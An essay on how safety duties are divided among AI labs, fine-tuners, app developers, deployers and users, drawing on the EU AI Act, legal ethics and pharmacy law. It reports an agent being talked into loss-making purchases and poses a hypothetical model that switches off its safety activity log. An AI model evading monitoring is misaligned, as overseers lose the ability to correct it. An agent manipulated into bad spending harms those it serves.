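# Role-based safety duties in the AI supply chain

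## Who makes up the AI supply chain, and what is a role-based safety duty?

The AI supply chain is the sequence of parties who train an AI model, modify it, build products on it, deploy it and use it. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, code, images or decisions, and many products may use the same model, even though the firms that make them took no part in training it. When such a product causes harm, several parties have usually contributed, and it can be hard to tell which of them should have prevented it. One common answer appeals to role-based duties, which are duties someone has because of their role. For example, a lifeguard has a duty to watch the pool that swimmers don't have. General duties, such as the duty not to injure people without good reason, apply to everyone.

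### The five roles

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose AI model. A second firm trains the model further on biological data so that it handles questions about cells and viruses better. A third firm uses the result to build an agent, which is software that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on outside systems with little supervision. This agent chooses, orders and pays for scientific supplies. A research company uses the agent for its purchasing, and an employee tells it what she needs for an experiment. One day, the agent orders materials that someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

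Parts of this chain already exist. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that train OpenAI's models further on their own legal data. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude act as an agent running a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to demand, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were small, but the agent made real purchases, and people could talk it into bad ones.

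Frontier researchers and their laboratory hold the role furthest upstream, meaning nearest to the original training. A frontier researcher works on training or improving the most capable models, and the laboratory is the organisation that trains such a model and decides on its release. They share a role because they do the same work, but they have different powers. A researcher may be the first to notice a flaw and still have no say over the release date.

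The next two roles are the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further for its own purposes, and the app developer, who builds a product on a model without necessarily retraining it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use "downstream developer" for both, meaning anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding (wrapping the model in software that extends what it can do) or other means. We treat them separately because fine-tuning alters the model itself and can undo safety training. For example, a fine-tuner can override a laboratory's training that taught a model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. An app developer may leave the model unchanged but change what it can reach, as the third firm in the example did by giving it the means to pay.

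The last two roles are the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the user, a person who gives the system instructions or relies on its output. Researchers and users are therefore individuals, while laboratories and deployers are organisations. Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuners and app developers range from single people to large corporations. Any duty on them has to allow for this range, since a test that is routine for a corporation may be beyond one programmer.

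Cloud companies and model hubs sit between these parties. Cloud companies rent out the computing power for training and running models, and model hubs are websites from which developers download published models. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) uses the term "infrastructure host" for a party that makes hardware, storage and networks available. Such parties could in principle refuse a dangerous customer, but the 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) assigned infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility for dealing with AI risks.

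The term "AI supply chain" simplifies what is really a network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 connected organisations. The network contains loops, as when data from users flows back to improve the models upstream. The search began from 36 large model providers, so coverage is densest around them and the true number of small downstream firms is presumably much higher. The paper also points out that one organisation often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes between systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that call on another company's model over the internet, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for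 a customer. A role is therefore something a party does in a particular case, and a firm with several roles takes on the duties of each.

The European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act left both definitions unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028.

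| Role | In the example | Nearest term in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier researcher and laboratory | Train the general-purpose model | Laboratory: provider of a general-purpose AI model. Researcher: none |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the model further on biology | Provider in some cases, depending on the EU's rules about modified models |
| App developer | Builds the ordering agent | Provider of an AI system |
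| Deployer | The research company | Deployer |
| User | The employee | None, since she works under the company's authority |

The two gaps in the right-hand column are for researchers and employees, who are both salaried individuals. Because these definitions apply to the firm, any duties a researcher or employee has must come mainly from ethics, professional norms or an employment contract.

Writers also use the labels differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the party that adapts a model and "user" for the party that the Act calls a deployer, so the research company in the example is a deployer under the Act but a user in the paper. The paper also adds a party that most lists leave out, the "recipient", who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it, such as anyone infected by the virus in the example.

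### Four senses of "responsible"

If the bad order goes through, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean quite different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, which it adapts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means only that a party was a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Every party in the example easily passes this test. There would have been no agent without the laboratory's model, for instance, and no order without the employee's request. Causation alone is therefore not enough to decide how to divide the work of prevention among them.

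Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a party's position. Porter and colleagues give criteria for assigning these well. The assignment should be clear and suit the context. The party must be able to carry out the assigned duties with the abilities and support it has, and those duties must not conflict with its others. Making the employee the final check on every order would fail these criteria if she sees only a product code and has four seconds to approve each one.

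Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Under negligence law in common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A party can therefore be a cause of the harm but not be liable for negligence, because the claimant fails to prove one of the other elements.

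Moral responsibility has a weaker and a stronger form. An outcome is attributable to a party that helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The party is also accountable, and deserves blame, if it fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect of one another. On this view, an AI agent bears neither form of responsibility. It has tasks but no duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise, so a firm cannot hand its own duty over to the software.

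Role-responsibility concerns what a party must do, while liability and blame concern what has already gone wrong. If the laboratory skips its safety tests and by luck nothing happens, it has failed in its duty, but nobody can sue it for negligence because there was no harm. Blame can also fall on someone who had little power to prevent the harm. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures upstream of her. The employee in the example, who was the last person involved before the order, is in much the same position.

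When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Role-based duties are an attempt to address it by settling in advance who must do what.

### Added duties and role exemptions

People who appeal to roles may be making either of two claims. One is that a role adds duties. For example, the firm that builds the ordering agent must check what the agent can buy, a duty that a stranger who has only heard of the product doesn't have. Hardly anyone disputes that roles add duties in general, though people dispute the details.

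The other claim is that a role removes duties. People claim a role exemption when they say their role morally permits them to ignore something that others would have to weigh. An engineer at the fine-tuning firm claims this exemption if she finds that the biology model gives usable advice on making a virus more dangerous, but reasons that testing for danger is the laboratory's job and screening customers is the app developer's.

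The laboratory's special duty to test means that it does wrong if it fails to test, but this does not settle whether the engineer, who now knows of the danger, may keep quiet. A division of labour can give her a good reason not to look for problems in other people's work, but that reason does not by itself permit her to disregard a problem she has found.

Porter and colleagues lean the same way when they write that no one should task an engineer with delivering on time if that conflicts with her duty to make the product acceptably safe. On their criteria, the task must give way. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, likewise want to include developers and adapters without reducing the duties of the regulated firm at the end of the chain, so their approach adds duties and exempts nobody. However, neither paper sets out to refute role exemptions, and moral philosophers still argue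 over whether some professions, especially courtroom advocates, really have them.

### Grounds for assigning a duty

Writers on the subject usually justify placing a duty on one party rather than another by some mixture of control, knowledge, causal contribution, benefit and having undertaken the task.

Control comes first because no one can have a duty to do something they are unable to do. Every party in the example has some control. The laboratory can withhold the model, the fine-tuner can leave dangerous material out of its data, the app developer can limit what the agent may buy, the research company can require a signature for unusual orders, and the employee can read the order before it goes out.

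Knowledge is spread differently. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how others will use them, while the firms at the far end of the chain know the use but may not know the failure modes. The parties in between, who customise the model for the settings where harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically able than the developers. Commercial secrecy stops firms from sharing some of this knowledge, and some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so no one knows of them in advance. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture. This is a strong argument for an easily overlooked duty to pass on what one knows to those who have control.

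Causal contribution matters because a party that creates or increases a risk has more reason to reduce it than a bystander. Every party in the chain contributes something, so causal contribution is more useful for measuring how much each party owes than for singling one out. Benefit matters because whoever profits from a risky activity should, in fairness, pay to make it safe. But benefit is a poor guide to who should do the work, since an investor in the laboratory may profit more than anyone and be unable to test a model. A party undertakes a task by promising to do it, signing a contract for it or taking a job that includes it. Others then rely on that party and stop doing the task themselves, so an undertaking can bind a party that was not otherwise the best placed to do the task.

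Published schemes combine these grounds in different ways. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to judge responsibility by obligation (how far a party should take the lead), capability, and causal influence on the harm. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that an organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which its information or capability is enough for constructive action, or is substantially greater than that of others in the chain. Capability here includes what the organisation has the opportunity to develop.

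Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, a firm has a duty if it has either enough capability or substantially more capability than the rest. Both the laboratory and the fine-tuner could test the biology model for dangerous answers, so both must, though they will duplicate some effort. If the duty fell only on a firm with substantially more capability than the rest, at most one of them would have to test. Including both conditions prevents a firm from excusing itself by naming a better-equipped one. But when duties overlap, each firm may assume that the other has run the test.

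### Catastrophic risk

How much overlap is worthwhile depends on what could go wrong. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than a million deaths or comparable damage. The threshold comes from Saeri and colleagues, who also counted more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. They concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent. The financial one does look low beside the others, since a single severe hurricane can cost as much, so "comparable damage" has to mean damage comparable to a million deaths.

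The threshold for catastrophe also has a large effect on the estimates. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks they considered. Estimates for the same date in earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the tournaments' stricter definition of catastrophe, which one tournament set at 800 million deaths.

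Most failures in the supply chain will fall far below either threshold. If the agent orders the wrong gloves, the research company can send them back, and if the agent overspends, a court can settle who pays. No firm in the example could compensate for a million deaths. For harm of that size, liability and blame are useful mainly because the prospect of them influences what people do beforehand, and prevention depends mostly on the forward-looking duties of the people who could still stop the order.

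## Can a role change what a person morally owes?

Philosophers have mostly discussed role exemptions, like the one the engineer at the fine-tuning firm claims, using the example of lawyers, who claim them openly. A defence lawyer may argue for the acquittal of a client she believes is guilty, and she may keep his secrets when anyone else would have to go to the police. If any role releases people from a general duty, hers probably does. Understanding what justifies her exemption would help in judging whether an AI researcher could have one.

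### The lawyer's exemption

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom's 1975 article *Lawyers as Professionals*. It describes "role-differentiated behavior", in which people in a role set aside considerations, especially moral ones, that would otherwise be relevant or even decisive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25 Wasserstrom, "Lawyers as Professionals"*, the notes for a 2012 class on the philosophy of law, covers his examples. Parents may put their own child ahead of needier children. A lawyer may help a client pursue any legal end, whatever she thinks of the end or the client. A scientist's role is to "expand the limits of human knowledge" without considering how people will use that knowledge, as in research on the theory of the atom.

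The scientist fits awkwardly in this list because, according to the notes, parents, lawyers and doctors each have a special relationship with particular people who depend on them, and scientists perhaps do not. Loyalty to a client can explain why a lawyer gives less weight to everyone else's interests. A scientist has no client, so an exemption for her would have to rest on something else, such as the value of the knowledge she produces.

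Wasserstrom put the burden of proof on defenders of role-differentiated behaviour, who must show that it is desirable. Presumably their reasons must come from outside the role, since "it's my job" leaves open whether the job should be like that. Placing the burden there seems right, because general duties protect people who never agreed to the role and may not know that it exists, and anyone who wants to suspend that protection owes them an explanation.

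Lawyers argue that if they refused to defend people they thought guilty, their private opinions would replace the public judgment of a judge and jury. They also argue that if they refused to help with legal aims they disliked, the country would become what Wasserstrom called an "oligarchy of lawyers". He accepted this argument for criminal trials because losing one's liberty is so serious, the state has vast resources for prosecution, and one may doubt that punishment is right even for the guilty. It also mattered to him that someone else in the courtroom argues the opposite case. But he doubted that the argument extends to most other legal work, such as drafting a spiteful will or finding a loophole for a rich taxpayer, and he noted that it requires great confidence in the legal system.

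Writers on legal ethics call the lawyers' own view of their role the "standard conception". The philosopher David Luban attributes two principles to it in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), which Wasserman summarises in a long review, *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (1990). Partisanship requires a lawyer to do everything within the law to help her client win. Nonaccountability, which is the role exemption, frees her from moral responsibility for doing so. Someone could accept the first principle and still blame lawyers for some of the results.

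### Luban's four steps

Luban rejects the idea that a good role settles every question about what its occupant may do. On that idea, a role gives people a reason to refuse even to consider moral objections to a particular act, and Luban thinks only a "moral prig" or a moral monster could live that way. He also rejects the opposite idea, that roles count for nothing. Instead, he asks anyone who wants to justify a harmful act by appeal to a role to show four things:

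1. The institution does moral good.
2. The structure of the institution calls for the role.
3. The obligation is essential to the role.
4. The obligation requires the act.

Even then, the person must weigh the resulting justification against the harm.

In Luban's main example, a logistics officer works for a charity whose only function is to bring food to people in a famine. To reach a remote village, she needs trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending someone to murder a man that night. He realises she has heard and tells her he will withhold the trucks if the man is warned and escapes. Ordinarily she would have to warn the man. But the charity saves many lives, it needs someone to arrange transport, arranging transport means getting the trucks, and getting the trucks requires her silence. Luban thinks these reasons together outweigh what she owes the victim.

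Luban then puts a team of anthropologists in the same village. Their research depends on their silence just as much as the delivery of food depends on hers. He concludes that they must speak, because an advance in anthropology is not worth an innocent life. The two cases differ only in how much good the institution does, so a role that passes the four steps gets no exemption, only a weight that depends on what the institution achieves.

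Luban and Wasserman disagree about a real case, the Lake Pleasant case, in which a man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two other teenagers he had killed, whom the police still listed as missing. The lawyers photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the families still hoped to find their children alive. Luban defends the lawyers with his four steps. He argues that their silence followed from the duty of confidentiality, which is necessary for an adequate criminal defence, and that zealous defence protects individuals against an overreaching state.

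Wasserman replies that the last step means something different in the two cases. The logistics officer had to stay silent to get the trucks, and people would have starved without them. The lawyers' silence was necessary only in the trivial sense that one must keep quiet to fulfil a duty to keep quiet. If they had tipped off the police, perhaps without their client suspecting, criminal defence in America would have carried on much as before. The general practice of confidentiality may well be essential, but a single breach would hardly damage it. If the good an institution does rarely depends on any single act, it can rarely justify a harmful one.

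The obvious reply, which Wasserman considers, is that a strict rule may work better than case-by-case judgment because people overestimate the harm in front of them and underestimate the slow damage to trust. If the rules allowed defence lawyers to make exceptions, they would soon make so many that the rule would have no force. Wasserman agrees, but he thinks this is a reason for legislators to write a strict rule, because their choice affects every case at once. It gives no further reason to stay silent to a lawyer who has already allowed for her own bias and still finds that silence does more harm than good. He therefore thinks the four steps suit people who design roles much better than people who occupy them.

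His objection depends on the breach staying small. Lake Pleasant became one of the best-known cases in American legal ethics, so if the lawyers had openly betrayed their client, other defendants might have told their own lawyers less. But the size of that damage is a factual question that has to be estimated in each case, so it doesn't give lawyers a standing exemption.

Wasserman doesn't conclude that the Lake Pleasant lawyers acted wrongly. If they had promised secrecy to get their client to confide in them, they had to keep the promise, as anyone would. That duty would come from ordinary morality, applied to the position they had put themselves in, and would hold even if the adversary system were hard to defend.

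### The executioner of Paris

Even if the good an institution does could justify a single act within it, the person performing the act might still do wrong. Applbaum (2000) argues this in *Ethics for Adversaries* using the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. After the Revolution, Sanson executed Louis and then served each new faction, often by beheading the people who had previously given him orders. He considered himself a professional with high standards in a necessary occupation.

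Applbaum constructs the best defence he can for the executioner Sanson as a dialogue between Sanson and a critic named Mercier, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* outlines. Sanson first argues that the rule of law needs a division of labour. The tribunal decides who dies and the executioner carries out the sentence, and if he let his own opinion interfere, he would replace law with whim. Mercier answers that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to be an executioner. He also objects that Sanson kills for any master. Sanson replies that he is not a mere instrument, because he serves public order and would resign if the state became so unstable that executions no longer helped to maintain order.

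Sanson's best argument is that if he refused to execute people he thought innocent, every execution he did perform would express his personal verdict, and he would become a killer who chose his victims. He concludes that a person must judge whether the role as a whole is worthy, not each act within it. Mercier replies that he is only asking Sanson to refuse some of the killings the role requires, not to add any of his own.

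Mercier seems right about this. Refusing some orders does not put a person in charge of all of them. If Sanson refused some executions, each killing would still require the court's sentence, but it would also require his agreement. In safety engineering or in AI, requiring two conditions before a dangerous act is usually better than requiring one.

Applbaum concludes that institutions and roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" for acts that would otherwise be wrong. To show why, he imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and harms others for their own advantage. In Roland, the same frauds and injuries occur, but each person commits them on behalf of a client and takes pride in serving the client faithfully. The victims in Roland are no better off. If it is wrong for someone to poison a neighbour's land for her own profit, it is hard to see how promising to do it for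 somebody else could make it right. Promises to do wrong have no moral force, which is why a contract killer can't justify a murder by citing his contract.

Professionals often defend an act by describing it differently. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something she knows is false may call it zealous advocacy. Applbaum responds that she still deceives the jury, whatever else the act may be called. He also objects to the argument that each person may attend to a narrow aim because the system as a whole takes account of everything. Anyone who relies on this argument must specify how narrow aims produce a good result and show that the conditions for it hold. They must then explain why a person should reason narrowly merely because it would be good if people did. For example, conflicting opinions may be good for public debate, but that gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one.

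He says "ordinarily" because he thinks a role can permit a harmful act when the people it harms could reasonably accept the arrangement, or when fair play among willing participants supports it. He finds that the adversary professions typically don't meet these conditions.

### The two-level defence

The most important reply to Applbaum and Wasserman is that they ask about the wrong thing, and it draws on John Rawls's distinction in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) between justifying a practice and justifying an act that falls under it. A legislature may set up a system of punishment because it deters crime. A judge in that system must sentence people for what they have done, and may not punish an innocent person even if the example would deter others. Her attention to guilt alone is part of what makes the system work, and the system's benefits, including deterrence, justify it.

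The philosopher Tim Dare uses this structure to defend lawyers in *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009). He argues that people in a free society disagree deeply about how to live, and that law lets them settle what each may do without first agreeing on morality. A lawyer who quietly withholds help from clients she disapproves of undoes that settlement for them. Dare thinks a lawyer must be zealous only in securing what the law gives her client, and need not pursue every advantage she could get from it. In *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*, the legal scholar W. Bradley Wendel similarly argues that law provisionally settles moral conflict by procedure, and that this settlement precludes people from acting on ordinary moral reasons, meaning those they would act on if there were no law on the matter. Wu (2025) goes further and argues that the standard conception, properly understood, never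 detached lawyers from common moral principles.

Wasserman objects that Rawls doesn't explain why a practice with good consequences should create a duty to conform when conforming does no good, which Wasserman calls "one of the unsolved mysteries of role morality". But the two-level defence does explain something Wasserman leaves out. If citizens have argued over a question in public, voted on it and set up courts to apply the answer, a lawyer who overrides the answer also overrides the people who took part, and she wrongs them even if her own view is better.

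The strength of this defence therefore depends on how well the moral questions have been settled. Wendel's lawyer may set certain moral questions aside because a legislature has already answered them and a court will hear both sides. If nobody has settled a question, or the only people who have discussed it work for one party, she has nothing to defer to.

### Where role duties get their force

The source of a role's added duties also matters for exemptions, because whatever makes those duties binding might be able to cancel other duties.

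Michael Hardimon, in "Role Obligations" (1994), defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that is attached to an institutional role, gets its content from the role's function, and gets its force from the role. He was attacking what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire such duties by signing up for them, and that duties nobody signed up for are "extremely problematic, if they exist at all". Most people think that sisters and citizens have duties, even though they never signed up for them. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, answers that a related version of the standard view is "standard" because it is true. He calls the simple version voluntarist, meaning that people have only the institutional duties they have freely promised or contracted to perform, and that rules an institution merely imposes on them have no moral force.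 As his title suggests, he thinks the justification for a role's duties has to come from outside the role.

Sciaraffa argues in the *European Journal of Philosophy* that a role can create a moral duty that rests on neither a promise nor a duty everyone already has. People who identify with a role gain meaning and self-determination by doing what it requires, and he argues that this, together with fairness to others who do their part, can ground the duty. Many scientists identify with their role in this way. But a person can also identify with a bad role, as Sanson did, so identification can at most strengthen a duty that is acceptable on other grounds.

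Sophia Moreau, a philosopher and legal scholar, thinks that no single account covers every role. In *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations* (2023) and an earlier draft, *Morality and Role Obligations*, she describes several ways roles bind people. Some roles make a vague general duty specific, as when a tax system turns part of the duty to help others into a sum of money. Other roles give one person power over people who depend on her. An army officer knows the terrain, the mission and the enemy's strength, while her soldiers know little and must obey her, so she owes them more care than she would owe a stranger. The United States Army treats this duty as non-delegable, so it remains hers even if someone else is better placed to keep the soldiers safe. Moreau adds that some duties come from the stories a community tells about itself, such as the duty of a Métis hunter in Canada to ask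 an animal's permission before killing it. She concedes that some readers will find this idea powerful and others will think it magic.

The officer's duty doesn't depend on whether her army is fighting a just war. If the war is unjust, she may have to stop fighting, but she must still get her soldiers to safety, leave them what supplies she can and explain herself. Moreau calls what is left of an overridden duty its "moral remainder".

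None of these accounts supports an exemption from moral duties. On a voluntarist view, a researcher who signs an employment contract owes her employer the work she promised, but the public didn't sign the contract and hasn't released her from any duty. On Moreau's view, knowledge and power over people who can't protect themselves create further duties. She also holds that a moral obligation is genuine only if binding someone to it respects everyone's life as equally valuable. A job requirement to disregard a danger to the public would fail that condition.

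### The researcher whose job is capability

Suppose a frontier researcher works on capability, or what a model can do, while a separate team works on safety. She develops a training method that makes the model much better at long tasks, but she notices in her results that the model now sometimes switches off the activity log the safety team uses to monitor it. She tells no one, because she thinks her job is capability and safety is for others.

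Luban would first ask her to show that her institution does moral good. Perhaps it does, since a laboratory's models may speed up medical research and save many people tedious work. But the charity in Luban's example existed only to save lives, whereas a laboratory also exists to make money, and its products could contribute to a catastrophe. She might reply that new knowledge is good in itself. Wasserstrom thought something similar about medicine. In a passage from *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, he says it is "intrinsically good to try to cure disease", but not intrinsically good to try to win every lawsuit. However, Luban's anthropologists were also pursuing knowledge, and one life was enough to outweigh it.

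A capability researcher's role is easier to justify. Modern AI research is too large for everyone to do everything, and a laboratory that wants capable models needs people who specialise in making them. She is therefore permitted to spend her working day on capability even though some safety problem may be more important, and she needn't repeat the safety team's tests.

The problem is with the obligation. Working on capability is essential to a capability researcher's role, but ignoring what she learns about danger along the way is not. A defence lawyer who passes her client's secrets to the police can no longer defend him properly, so secrecy is close to the core of her job. A capability researcher who reports a fault in the log can still do capability research, and her colleagues may be glad to know about the fault.

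Her obligation doesn't require silence either. The logistics officer would have lost the trucks by speaking, whereas the researcher would lose an afternoon, or at worst the laboratory would postpone a release. Suppose, for illustration, that her silence raises by one in 100,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. Her silence then causes ten deaths on average. She can't know the real figure, and people can justify almost anything with a tiny made-up probability, but she doesn't need a precise one when so little would be lost by speaking. Wasserman's objection further weakens her case for silence, because one report will not stop AI research and so she can't defend her silence by pointing to the good that AI research does.

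She might still argue that someone else would do the work anyway. Even if that justifies taking the job, it doesn't justify hiding what she found while doing it.

Her position is stronger if she reports the fault to the safety team, they investigate and decide it is harmless, and she continues despite privately disagreeing. She is then more like Dare's or Wendel's lawyer, who leaves a question to the people whose job is to settle it. Whether she may defer to the safety team depends on who they are and what they can do.

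### Is there a judge or an opposing counsel?

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Douglas (2003) compares scientists with defence lawyers to test whether their role exempts them from ordinary moral duties. A defence lawyer need not report a past crime that she learns about from her client, though other people would have to. According to Douglas, this works only because a rigid structure defines the lawyer as her client's advocate and gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Scientists have long claimed a similar freedom. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that the search for knowledge demands so much of people that they can accept "no handicaps". Douglas answers that nobody believes knowledge outranks everything else, or we would hand over our children for experiments with chemicals, and that science has no structure that assigns the neglected duties to anyone.

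Rival AI laboratories compete with each other, as opposing lawyers do. But a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue for opposite conclusions, while the laboratories all want more capable models, so competition between them doesn't balance capability against safety. It would do so only if customers could tell which model was safer and cared enough to choose it, and most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not customers.

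A laboratory's safety team is closer to opposing counsel. Its members look for dangers that a capability researcher may prefer not to find, and they know enough to argue with her. But both sides work for the same employer, which also decides on the release. Few people would trust a trial in which the defendant employed the prosecutor and the judge, even if both were honest. Safety teams can still be useful, since a laboratory can have its own reasons to avoid a disaster, but their approval is less conclusive than a court's verdict.

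A regulator is the closest equivalent to a judge. The officials who enforce the EU's AI Act, for example, don't depend on a laboratory for their salaries. But a regulator who relies on what a laboratory chooses to send hears only one side, without the independently gathered evidence that a judge would get from an opposing party.

Douglas explains why outsiders would find it hard to take over the whole job. Scientists make many important choices during the work itself, such as how to adjust a method or interpret odd data, and the published report may not mention them. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, scientists on the project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe, one of those scientists, worked through the physics and found that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else could have thought of the danger and checked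 it. To relieve scientists of such worries altogether, overseers would have to follow a project at every stage and have the authority to change it, and scientists would lose most of their freedom to direct their own work. She concludes that scientists must choose between keeping that freedom and giving up the duty to consider such dangers, and that for now they have the duty.

The choice is somewhat different in a company. A frontier researcher already answers to managers who can redirect her project, so close oversight would restrict her freedom less than it would a university physicist's. A laboratory could give an independent reviewer access to its training records and the power to halt a release, which would make its oversight much more like a courtroom's. Yet the reviewer would still depend on researchers to point out what was odd in the records, because the person who claims the exemption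 is often the only one who saw what happened. A prosecutor has the police to investigate for her and doesn't need the defence lawyer's help.

Courts also favor the accused, and AI development should not favor the laboratory in the same way. Luban supports full partisanship only for people accused of crimes, and perhaps for other vulnerable clients facing powerful institutions, because it helps the weaker side. The legal system accepts that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. Between a laboratory and the public, the laboratory is the stronger side, at least in what it knows and what it can decide. Releasing a dangerous model is also worse than delaying a safe one. Delay may be expensive, and people may even die if the model would have helped to cure a disease, but the laboratory can still release it later, whereas nobody can recall a model that has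 already helped someone to start a pandemic. If AI development had a courtroom, the burden of proof should therefore be on the laboratory, and the researcher who noticed something wrong with the log would be one of the first witnesses.

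## What do medicine and engineering show about dividing safety duties?

Lawyers defend their exemption partly by arguing that someone else in the courtroom represents the other side. Doctors, pharmacists and engineers seldom make a similar claim. Their roles mostly add duties, and the disputes in these fields are about how one person's duties fit with another's, such as whether a pharmacist may simply trust the doctor or whether a manager may overrule an engineer. AI firms face similar questions when one relies on another's safety tests.

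### The pharmacist's second check

In the United States, a doctor who prescribes an opioid and the pharmacist who fills the prescription share responsibility for judging whether the patient needs the drug, even though the pharmacist has never examined the patient. The federal regulation *Purpose of issue of prescription*, in the eCFR, makes the doctor responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, but adds that "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an order written outside the usual course of treatment can be penalized, as can the doctor who wrote it.

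The duty covers only controlled substances, drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people abuse them. The pharmacist doesn't have to repeat the diagnosis, but she has to look for warning signs that the prescription has no medical purpose. FDA Law Blog's *Prescribing Red Flags* quotes a government complaint that describes pharmacists as trained to recognise and assess such signs, which include very large quantities and early refills. If she has doubts, Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* suggests that she phone the doctor. A good explanation may resolve her doubts, but the doctor's insistence alone doesn't change her liability, which under the rule depends on what she knows.

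The pharmacist's check adds to the doctor's because she can see things the doctor can't. She may have prescriptions from three doctors for the same patient, or a line of customers with identical prescriptions from one clinic. Similarly, the firm that built the ordering agent may be unable to repeat the laboratory's tests of the model, but it can notice that a customer is buying the ingredients of something dangerous in small separate batches.

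The arrangement has also failed on a large scale. In April 2025 the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay $300 million, plus another $50 million if the company changes hands before fiscal year 2032, to settle claims that it had filled millions of invalid prescriptions over about a decade. According to the Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350M*, the government alleged that the chain rushed its pharmacists, withheld its data on suspicious prescribers from them and prevented them from warning one another about particular doctors. Richer (2026), in *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, reports similar allegations that thin staffing and performance targets at CVS led pharmacists to skip checks. No court found either company liable. CVS admitted no wrongdoing and had earlier complained that the standards for its pharmacists were vague and kept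 changing.

If the allegations are right, each pharmacist had a clear duty, but her employer made it nearly impossible to perform. The Walgreens settlement therefore gives the company its own duties. For seven years, it must verify that its pharmacies have enough staff to make the checks and block prescriptions from doctors it knows are writing illegitimate ones. An AI company that tells an engineer to watch for misuse would likewise have to give her the time and usage data she needs.

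### When a drug maker may rely on the doctor

Manufacturers usually have to warn the people who use their products. For prescription drugs, most American courts accept a warning to the doctor instead, under the learned intermediary doctrine. Unlike the manufacturer, the doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh a technical warning against it. The manufacturer must still give the doctor a full warning.

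Courts reject the learned intermediary defence when there is no informed intermediary. The simplest case is a manufacturer that tells doctors too little. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a woman's breast implant ruptured, and the manufacturer had known of unexplained ruptures but had not adequately warned surgeons. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a manufacturer may rely on a doctor to warn patients only when the doctor's knowledge approximates its own. It also held that the manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that the surgeon might not have passed on a proper warning.

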